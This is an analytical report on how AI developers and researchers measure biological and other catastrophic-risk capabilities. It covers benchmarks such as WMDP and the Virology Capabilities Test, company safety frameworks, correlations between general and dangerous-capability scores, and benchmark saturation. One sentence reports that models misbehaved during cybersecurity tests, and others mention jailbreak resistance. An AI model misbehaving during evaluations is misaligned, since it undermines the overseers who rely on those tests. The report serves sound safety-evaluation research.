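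WMDP leaves out sensitive and export-controlled information because anyone can download it. Its questions cover knowledge that comes before the hazardous information, lies close to it or forms part of it. This suits one of the benchmark's two purposes, helping researchers develop "unlearning", a way of removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model. If the questions are close enough to the dangerous material, a method that removes one should remove much of the other. But WMDP therefore cannot directly test the most dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues treat a high score as weak evidence of danger, because a model might know the facts and still be unable to combine them into the steps needed for a weapon. Epoch AI thought many of the questions resembled a science quiz.

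The research organisation FutureHouse created LAB-Bench to measure how useful AI could be as an assistant in biology research generally. Its questions involve reading scientific figures, manipulating DNA sequences and planning experiments. In the ProtocolQA section, the test-makers change or delete a step in a published laboratory protocol and ask the model which correction would make the procedure work. Like Batalis, Epoch AI is sceptical of planted errors, and points out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to fix both problems with new questions based on protocols that experts had carried out themselves and that were not available online. The errors are in hands-on steps such as preparing tissue.

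The Virology Capabilities Test, built by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers practical troubleshooting. A typical question describes a virology experiment that has gone wrong, often with a photograph, and lists several statements about it. The model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The questions are meant to be important in practice and impossible to answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists who could search the web scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

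The experts' score is low partly because the marking is strict, with credit only for judging every statement in a question correctly. Suppose each question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The expert will get the whole question right 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the time. Someone who judged 85% of the statements correctly would score 44%. The best model in June 2025 scored 43.8%, about twice the expert average, but if the real questions work roughly like this, its advantage on each statement was much smaller. Some questions are also so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on.

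Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about weapons than the other two, because it tests practical knowledge relevant to making animal viruses. This seems right, since a novice whose experiment failed needs to know what went wrong. But the model receives a description written by an expert who knew which details mattered, and a novice might leave them out.

The tests also differ in size. The table gives the 95% margin of error for a model that scores 50%, assuming the questions are a random sample of those the makers could have asked.

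| Test | Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology part | 1,273 | ±3 points |
| ProtocolQA, as Amazon used it | 108 | ±9 points |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only part | 101 | ±10 points |
| ProtocolQA, in a report on Code World Model | 82 | ±11 points |

On a test of about 100 questions, a rise from 45% to 52% could easily be due to chance. ProtocolQA appears twice because developers do not all use the same version. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) lists 108 questions and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists 82, while OpenAI wrote a version in which the model answers in its own words. ProtocolQA scores in different reports may therefore come from different tests. WMDP has changed too, from 4,157 questions in one version to 3,668 in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark*.

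### Epoch's audit and the ASL-3 decision

In June 2025 Epoch AI examined how eight developers tested their models for biological risk. It found published evaluations from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, though Meta's had very little detail, and none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The rest were mainly red-teaming and uplift trials, which the companies usually described so briefly that Epoch could not tell what they measured. The companies' results could not easily be compared either, because each company ran private tests on its own models.

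Epoch found that the published tests barely covered the two obstacles that sceptics stress, manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. It was unsure how much weight to give these obstacles, because virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other difficulties and many people already have access to laboratories. Overall, it thought the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but did make the danger plausible.

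Anthropic had just faced this problem with Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Epoch thought that decision was largely justified.

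The decision put the burden of proof on those claiming safety, which is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic and the precaution is manageable. The *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was treating several of its models as able to provide this kind of help.

Other companies reached different conclusions. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on the Virology Capabilities Test at the time of Epoch's audit, yet OpenAI judged that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. The two companies used similar definitions of the danger, so they probably disagreed about how much evidence it takes to rule it out.

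### Which result would count as dangerous

Readers could not resolve that disagreement because the companies had not explained how they drew their conclusions from the scores. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) reviews the reports one by one. OpenAI gave o3 four biology tests. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI called it nearly saturated, and OpenAI's models matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not say why these results fell short of its threshold or what result would have crossed it. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human results.

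Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly without explaining them. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4, did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but did not say which tests led to that conclusion. Stein-Perlman objects that being less capable than Opus 4 does not make Sonnet 4 safe. One of the thresholds may have been impossible to reach. In a weapons-planning trial, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement on a baseline of 25% as a sign of serious additional risk, which would require a score of 125%. Epoch also noticed this and could not tell whether scores could exceed 100%.

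OpenAI said its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous. One of them, Deep Research, had solved 70% of these challenges, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would have been dangerous.

Companies have some reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of a weapons test could help an attacker. But this cannot explain most of the omissions, because a company could publish the range of possible scores, what result would change its conclusion, and why, without revealing any test questions.

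Company policies are vague in the same way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable way to tell when a model had reached them. The scores reflect written policies, so a company with a vague policy might still act carefully, but nobody outside the company could check.

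### Comparing models with one another

A company that has not set a fixed danger threshold can still compare its model with others. The report on Amazon's Nova Premier says the model's scores on hazardous knowledge fall within the typical range for leading models, which it gives as 40% to 90%. The Code World Model report says the model did no better than other open models on the Virology Capabilities Test and on a newer test of practical knowledge about human pathogens. That sounds reassuring, but the same results also put the model roughly level with human experts.

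Microsoft has made general benchmarks the first stage of its safety process. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company monitors six broad abilities as "leading indicators" of danger:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long documents
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

For its initial screening, Microsoft uses a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, which leaves room to see improvement. It runs the tests during and after training, again before release, and then at least every six months. A model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to a deeper assessment, which includes adversarial testing, a serious attempt to draw out the model's full capabilities, and a judgement about how much more it would help users than existing tools do. Microsoft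 then rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical, using written descriptions rather than numerical cut-offs. It argues that descriptions are more flexible while the science of testing is still developing.

Results on the general benchmarks determine which models get the weapons tests, so a model that does not stand out on them may never be tested for weapons risks. Under the previous version of Microsoft's framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), a model had frontier capabilities if it far outperformed the best existing models in one of the six areas or beat them in most. A model that only equalled the leaders did not qualify. This was a reasonable filter when the leaders seemed safe. It works less well now that Anthropic treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons, because a model slightly behind those could still be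 dangerous. Microsoft rates a model "high" if it gives meaningful help to someone with a science education who is trying to make a known CBRN weapon.

Microsoft's 2026 framework drops the definition of frontier capabilities, so outsiders can no longer tell how good a score must be to trigger the deeper assessment. Both the 2025 and 2026 frameworks say Microsoft intends to replace this screening with more direct tests of dangerous capabilities as methods improve. Microsoft has added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks, but is still working out how to test for them before release and what level of risk to accept.

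Anthropic uses general comparisons too. Its July 2026 summary of Claude Opus 5's safety evaluations begins with the finding that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. A month earlier, it said Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier set by its larger models, though it also tested Sonnet 5 for several specific risks. Such comparisons save effort, but they are only as reliable as the original judgement that the older model was safe. Stelling and colleagues add that when companies measure risk against their competitors, standards can fall across the industry.

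Comparison is even less useful for a model that anyone can download. The abstract of Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. But users can retrain an open model to stop refusing, so its capabilities matter more than its refusals. The full report does have separate sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking.

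### From scores to expert judgement

The version of its policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic now also publishes regular risk reports covering all its models. In June 2026, its evaluation for CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic training, still included the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the older tests.

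An overall assessment can include evidence that no benchmark would provide. With Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

It is also harder for outsiders to check. The *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the CB-2 threshold, which is the ability to replace a world-leading specialist in developing a novel weapon. But it finds that this conclusion depends mostly on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three on chemical weapons. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for this threshold since May 2026. Anthropic had let outside organisations examine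 a near-final version of the model for other dangers, such as autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no such check for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers want an independent assessor to see the unpublished evidence and question Anthropic about it.

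## Whether general scores move together with dangerous-capability scores

Microsoft, in its screening, and Anthropic, in its comparisons between models, both assume that models with higher general scores also have more dangerous capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this assumption and found that scores for hazardous knowledge very closely tracked general scores. But the models it tested ranged from tiny to very large. A company usually wants to compare its new model with others of about the same strength, and there is much less evidence that the scores move together among such models.

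### A capability score from twelve tests

Ren and colleagues suspected that many "safety" benchmarks really measure general capability, which would let a company train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety. To test this, they needed a single number for general capability and a way to compare it with scores on any other test.

The study standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and a medical exam called MedQA, because a ten-point lead may be large on one benchmark and small on another. For each benchmark, it subtracted the average score from each model's score and divided the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. If the average is 60% and the standard deviation is 10 points, a model that scores 75% gets +1.5.

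They then calculated the first principal component, a weighted sum of the 12 standardised scores, with weights chosen to spread the models as far apart as possible. The component accounted for 70.8% of the variance, or total variation, in the scores. If the benchmarks had been unrelated, it would still have accounted for about a fifth because of chance patterns among so few models. They used each model's value on the component as its capability score, which was 4.85 for the large Mixtral 8x22B and −7.56 for the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B.

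The last step was to calculate the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. This compares only the order in which two tests rank the models. It is 100% (or 1) if the orders are identical, zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

Ren and colleagues reversed the scoring of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking, so that more hazardous knowledge meant a lower score. The correlations with general capability were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity, so more capable models strongly tended to have more hazardous knowledge. The biology correlation implies that in roughly 85% of pairs of models, the one with the higher capability score also answered more of the biology questions correctly.

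The general benchmarks correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. That comparison makes WMDP's correlation look a little stronger than it should, because a score built from 12 tests contains less noise than a score from one. Like some of the general benchmarks, WMDP also consists of multiple-choice questions about facts. The result is good evidence that models which know more science also know more hazardous science, but it provides little evidence about skills such as troubleshooting an experiment.

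Ren and colleagues also estimated the computing power used to train most of the models. These estimates correlated with the WMDP biology score at −91.1%, slightly more strongly than the capability score did. The simplest explanation is that bigger models had learned more about everything.

### The pattern in newer models

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier, but a single factor still explains most of the variance in newer models' scores. It accounts for 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and for 79.4% among frontier models in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five tests.

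These percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests. The 90% comes from five familiar tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The research organisation Epoch AI used more varied tests, including operating a computer, understanding video and running a simulated factory, and found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the first component explained only about half of the variance. In an older study described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Burnell and colleagues found three separable factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

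Scores on particular pairs of tests can also be almost uncorrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some pairs in that analysis had only five models in common, though, so this result may be due to chance.

The newer studies repeat Ren's finding about general capability but not the one about weapons, for which the recent evidence is mostly trends. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* describes tests of 27 models on eight benchmarks, some covering ordinary biology and others hazardous subjects. Over three years, the best score on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test rose more than fourfold. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that may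 be relevant to real-world risks.

SecureBio combines its own tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, which has risen clearly from one generation of models to the next. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio plots biological capability against cyber capability and expects biology to follow the same course as hacking. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a speaker from the field reports that trends in other domains "seem to be lining up with bio". So dangerous capabilities have not obviously lagged behind general ones. But language models have improved at nearly everything since 2023, and any two scores that rise over the same period will look related even if they are otherwise unconnected.

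### Putting different tests on one scale

Epoch AI has compared benchmarks more systematically. It calculated the Spearman correlation between scores on each pair of 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. For two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, the median was 0.79, and for two in different categories it was only slightly lower, at 0.68.

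Epoch built the Epoch Capabilities Index because of this agreement. The index combines 41 benchmarks, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It is meant to compare models that have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks, such as one from 2023 and one from 2026. Averaging their scores would understate the newer model's ability if its benchmarks were harder. Epoch instead estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time, much as examiners do when students take different exams.

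Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

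| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs to gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes better between models of similar ability, but only over a narrow range.

A computer program searches for the model abilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes that best fit all the known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same one. If a model did well on an old benchmark and badly on a new one, the new one is probably harder, so a model that does well on it should get a higher rating even if it was never tested on the old one. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5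 at 150.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the modelling assumptions determine the size of an interval on this scale, as they do with IQ, so going from 140 to 150 may not be the same increase in ability as going from 130 to 140. The formula also doesn't convert points into danger, so a threat might become feasible at 152, at 170, or at no particular value.

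The formula also gives two models with the same ability the same expected score on every benchmark, so it cannot represent a model that is mediocre at most things and excellent at virology. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low ratings despite being very capable in their own fields. The general index also contains almost no hacking tests, so Epoch AI added 34 to make a separate cyber version, as *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

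### Two generations of models

Correlations like Epoch's can be high even when a general test is useless for comparing similar models. For example, four older models and four newer ones might all take a general test, A, and a test of dangerous capability, B, with the scores on each test ranked from 1 (lowest) to 8 (highest).

| | Ranks on test A | Ranks on test B |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
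| Newer models | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 5, 7 |

To get the Spearman correlation, take the difference between each model's two ranks and square it. The squares are 1, 4, 4 and 1 in each generation, which makes 20 altogether. For n models, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 120/504 = 0.76.

That is slightly higher than Epoch's median. But within either generation, the sum of squares is 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/60 = 0.

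The overall correlation of 0.76 between tests A and B comes entirely from the newer models doing better on both. In all 16 pairs of one older and one newer model, the model that does better on A also does better on B. The same is true of only six of the 12 pairs from the same generation, which is what we would expect by chance.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives the same warning about its own figures: "models separated by years differ on almost any task". One measure in its data covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would rank those two correctly. High correlations can also arise by chance in small samples. Two unrelated tests with only five models in common would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

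The same concern applies to Ren's results, because the models differed so much in size. But differences between generations probably don't explain the whole general factor. *One Capability or Many?* looked at a snapshot of frontier models, where those differences should matter much less, and still found that one component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. This suggests that general tests agree with one another even among leading models. Showing that dangerous-capability tests agree too would require a similar study of those tests, on models released within a few months of each other. SecureBio's index would be a good place to start, because SecureBio calculates it by the same method as Epoch's.

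Companies mostly need to compare models within a generation. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model of roughly the same age and strength. In the imaginary example, a company that used test A to judge how two such models compare on test B would be wrong half the time.

### How the choice of metric changes the answer

The correlation also depends on how the test is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what agents did and judges whether each was unsafe. This tests a model's ability to recognise danger rather than cause it, but both kinds of test have the same statistical problem.

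R-Judge's official metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Wang and colleagues also calculated specificity, the share of harmless records the model calls harmless, and balanced accuracy, which averages specificity with the share of unsafe records caught. They compared each metric with scores on MMLU and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

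| Metric for R-Judge | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 |

All three rows use the same answers from the same 20 models. More knowledgeable models are much better at judging danger as measured by F1, but knowledge makes hardly any difference to specificity. This is because more knowledgeable models caught more of the unsafe records, which raises F1 and balanced accuracy but doesn't affect specificity.

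F1 is a particularly poor metric here. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7% of the time, giving it an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Another of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, gives models harmful tasks that take several steps and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score and was also one of the weakest models on GPQA. It may have refused the tasks, or it may have tried and failed. Because the score counts both as safe, a correlation between it and general capability would mix refusal with inability.

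Makers of dangerous-capability tests face similar choices, such as whether to count a refusal as a wrong answer. SecureBio finds that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards that make the models refuse risky biology questions. If refusals count as failures, a newer model can score below its predecessor even when it has at least as much biology knowledge, which lowers the correlation between these scores and general capability.

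Wang and colleagues also nearly reported a relationship that disappeared when they tested more models. With their first seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising harmless records were more likely to carry out harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many claims about how benchmarks relate to one another are based on samples not much larger than seven models.

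### General scores as an early warning

General scores are still useful. If every new generation of models has been better than the last at both general and hazardous tasks, a large rise in general scores is a good reason to expect a rise in scores on hazardous tasks. A general test can support this prediction even if it can't rank two similar models, just as test A correctly ordered all 16 pairs from different generations. Whether the improvement comes from size, computing power or better training matters little, as long as the cause continues to affect both kinds of task.

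Some of the methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) first predict a general measure, such as the first principal component, from a model's release date or training compute, and then use an S-shaped curve to convert it into an expected score on a specific benchmark, such as the hacking test Cybench. These forecasts are imprecise. For SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, the prediction for early 2026 was 55% with little elicitation and 85% with a lot. A gap that wide could easily be the difference between a safe model and a dangerous one, so a general score is better for deciding when to run specific tests than for predicting their results.

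Even if models' scores on general and dangerous-capability tests moved together, that would also not show that either test tracks real harm. A virology test and a science exam could rank every model identically because both reward good answers to well-written questions, yet neither would show whether a novice could grow a virus with a model's help. According to NTI (2026), a security organisation that has convened a working group on biological evaluations, even specialised tests of models, safeguards and human performance do not "directly measure biological risk".

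General scores correlate even less with the other properties that affect how dangerous a model is. *PropensityBench* (2025) finds a correlation of only about 0.10 between how safely models behave and their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), with correlations between −28% and −43%.

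*FUSE* measures how much 12 commercial models know about chemical and biological hazards, how well they resist persistent attempts to get harmful answers, and how usable those answers are when the attempts succeed. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. With so few models, even the 0.56 correlation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.86. The trends over 41 months are easier to interpret. Hazardous knowledge rose in every model family, while resistance to attack improved in only some. A higher general score may be a sign that a model has more hazardous knowledge, but it gives little indication of how easily an attacker could extract that knowledge.

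Whether general scores will keep working as a warning depends on why abilities have risen together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one.

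Epoch found weak evidence in its 2025 data that a model's strengths depend partly on what its developer concentrates on. After the general component, the next largest one separated models that were good at agent tasks from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch called this component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at the agent-task end. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits apparently did not carry over fully to mathematics. The component was only borderline statistically significant.

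If general and hazardous abilities don't have to move together, a developer could break the link between them in either direction. Removing hazardous knowledge through unlearning would produce a model with high general scores and low dangerous-capability scores. Training a model heavily on virology could do the opposite, so a company that does this should test the model for biological danger whatever its general scores are.

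## What is lost when tests are saturated

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its capability index because the leading models had saturated it. The best score was 38.8% when the questions came out in 2023. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 the top five models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. A firm that ranks models can switch to a harder test, but a company judging whether its models are dangerous loses more, because it relies on low scores as evidence of safety and its best models no longer get them.

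### A study of sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are so close together that the differences could be due to chance, and are also near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores bunch together well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and the scores of better models may spread out again.

The study began with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers. It kept text-only benchmarks that several reports had used and that had an up-to-date leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, for a total of 60. These include none of the biology tests that companies use to look for weapons risks.

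For each benchmark they took the gap between the first and fifth models and divided it by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance:

saturation index = e^(−(gap / standard error)²)

The saturation index is 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models tie and approaches zero as the gap between their scores grows. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the first model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. That 1-point gap was smaller than the standard error of 3.4 points, so the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap was 11.4 points and the index was 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

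That figure of nearly half depends heavily on how the study calculated the standard error. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the study used the square root of the number of questions in place of the actual number, so MATH-500 counted as having about 22 questions. With all 500 counted, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which is low. When the study used the actual number of questions for every benchmark, only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of five, though most moved only to a neighbouring category and their ranking changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

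The index also leaves out the second half of the definition. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top scores are only about 79%. By the study's definition, LiveBench may have stagnated.

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that keep a benchmark useful for longer. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the crowdsourced ones were older on average, so it is hard to say how much the experts contributed. Hiding the test data made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden data, so the study could have missed a large effect. The result is still plausible, because a model that can't memorise the answers can still learn the subject.

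### Score histories

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety created Humanity's Last Exam because leading models had caught up with people on MMLU and GPQA. It covers many academic subjects and was meant to be the last exam of its kind. The best model scored 8% in early 2025, when Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam*. By April the top score on the text-only questions was 18.6%, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools.

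Tools probably explain only part of the rise. Artificial Analysis runs the refined version, HLE-Diamond, without tools, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026. The two versions contain different questions, so nobody can say exactly how much the tools added.

In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most published biology tests. By June 2025, Epoch AI considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, but not the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3 had scored about twice the expert average on that test, and it outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in each one's own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

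The format of a test affects how soon models saturate it. The original ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, is multiple choice. OpenAI's version requires written answers, and the company reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on it, still below the experts' 54%.

Newer tests have not stayed difficult for long either. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Bryce Cai of SecureBio describes many biology tests as "pretty much saturated". SecureBio has since built ABC-Bench, in which an AI agent writes computer scripts or laboratory protocols for biological tasks. Models that do not refuse the tasks already match the median expert, and SecureBio has checked some of the protocols in a laboratory.

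A model can beat the experts on a test long before the test is saturated. OpenAI's o3 outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but even o3 got more than half of the questions wrong, so the test could still rank later models. OpenAI could no longer cite the score as evidence that its model knew less than a virologist, however. For a safety judgement, losing that evidence may matter more than losing the ability to rank models.

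### Wrong answers in the answer key

Scores can also stop rising because the test contains mistakes, as happened with MMLU. The research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam had incorrect or misleading answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* explains that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully.

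In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. They confirmed 668 questions as written and repaired 1,143, but could not determine whether the other 689 were sound. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong.

If a quarter of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer will score about 75%, unless it has memorised the errors. Good models will cluster near that score, which can look like the limit of their ability. The 74.2% on the original Humanity's Last Exam could be close to a ceiling set by such errors. The 68% on HLE-Diamond is easier to interpret because its makers cleaned up the questions, so a larger share of the 32% marked wrong are probably questions the model could not answer.

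Suppose a company decides that a score of 80% on a virology test would be alarming, but a quarter of the answers in the test's answer key are wrong. No model is likely to reach that threshold, however much virology it knows, and the company will mistake the low score for the limit of the model's ability. Correcting the answer key solves this problem. When scores approach 100% on sound questions, the models have mastered the material, but the company needs harder questions to find out how much more they can do.

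One way to find bad questions is to look at those that all the leading models miss. If several models independently give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times and compared their answers with the official one, but human experts made the final decision.

### How saturation weakens a safety judgement

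A test gradually loses its value as harmless models improve and more of them pass it. The table shows this decline for one test, using illustrative pass rates and a 20% starting probability of danger in every row. The middle row is the earlier worked example.

| State of the test | Harmless models that pass | Dangerous models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
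|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 5% | 95% | 83% | 1% |
| Partly outgrown | 60% | 95% | 28% | 3% |
| Saturated | 98% | 99% | 20% | 11% |

Out of 1,000 models, 198 dangerous and 784 harmless ones pass the saturated test. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is 198/982, or 20.2%, compared with 20% before the test. Only 18 models fail, and two of those are dangerous, so a fail is weak evidence of safety. Once a test is saturated, many of the failures may come from refusals or marking errors, which affect dangerous and harmless models alike.

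The starting probability that a model is dangerous probably rises as models improve. A test may become saturated either because harmless models have learned the material or because more models have become dangerous, and the scores look the same in both cases. Epoch AI took the second possibility seriously in its 2025 audit but found the high scores too ambiguous to settle the matter.

If the leading models have all saturated a sound test of a skill that an attack requires, lack of that skill no longer stops any of them from helping. Someone estimating the risk of the whole attack should assume that the models can supply that skill and concentrate on the remaining obstacles. But the result can't help a company show that its own model is safer than the rest.

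### What an old test is still good for

Saturation only affects the measurement of top-scoring models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that a saturated benchmark may still work as a coarse filter even when it can no longer rank similar models. For example, if a small model scores close to 25% on WMDP's four-choice questions, about what it would get by guessing, that is still good evidence that it lacks the knowledge being tested, provided it was properly elicited.

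The evidence is weaker for an open model, because anyone who downloads it can train it on the missing material. A high score can still be useful. When an open model first matches the biology scores that Claude Opus 4 had when Anthropic tightened its safeguards, governments learn that a similar level of knowledge is available to people whom no company can monitor. An old test is better than a new one for this comparison, because Claude Opus 4's scores on it already exist. But open models close to the frontier will all pass it, so it can't show which is the most dangerous.

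Stricter scoring can also make an easy test informative again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

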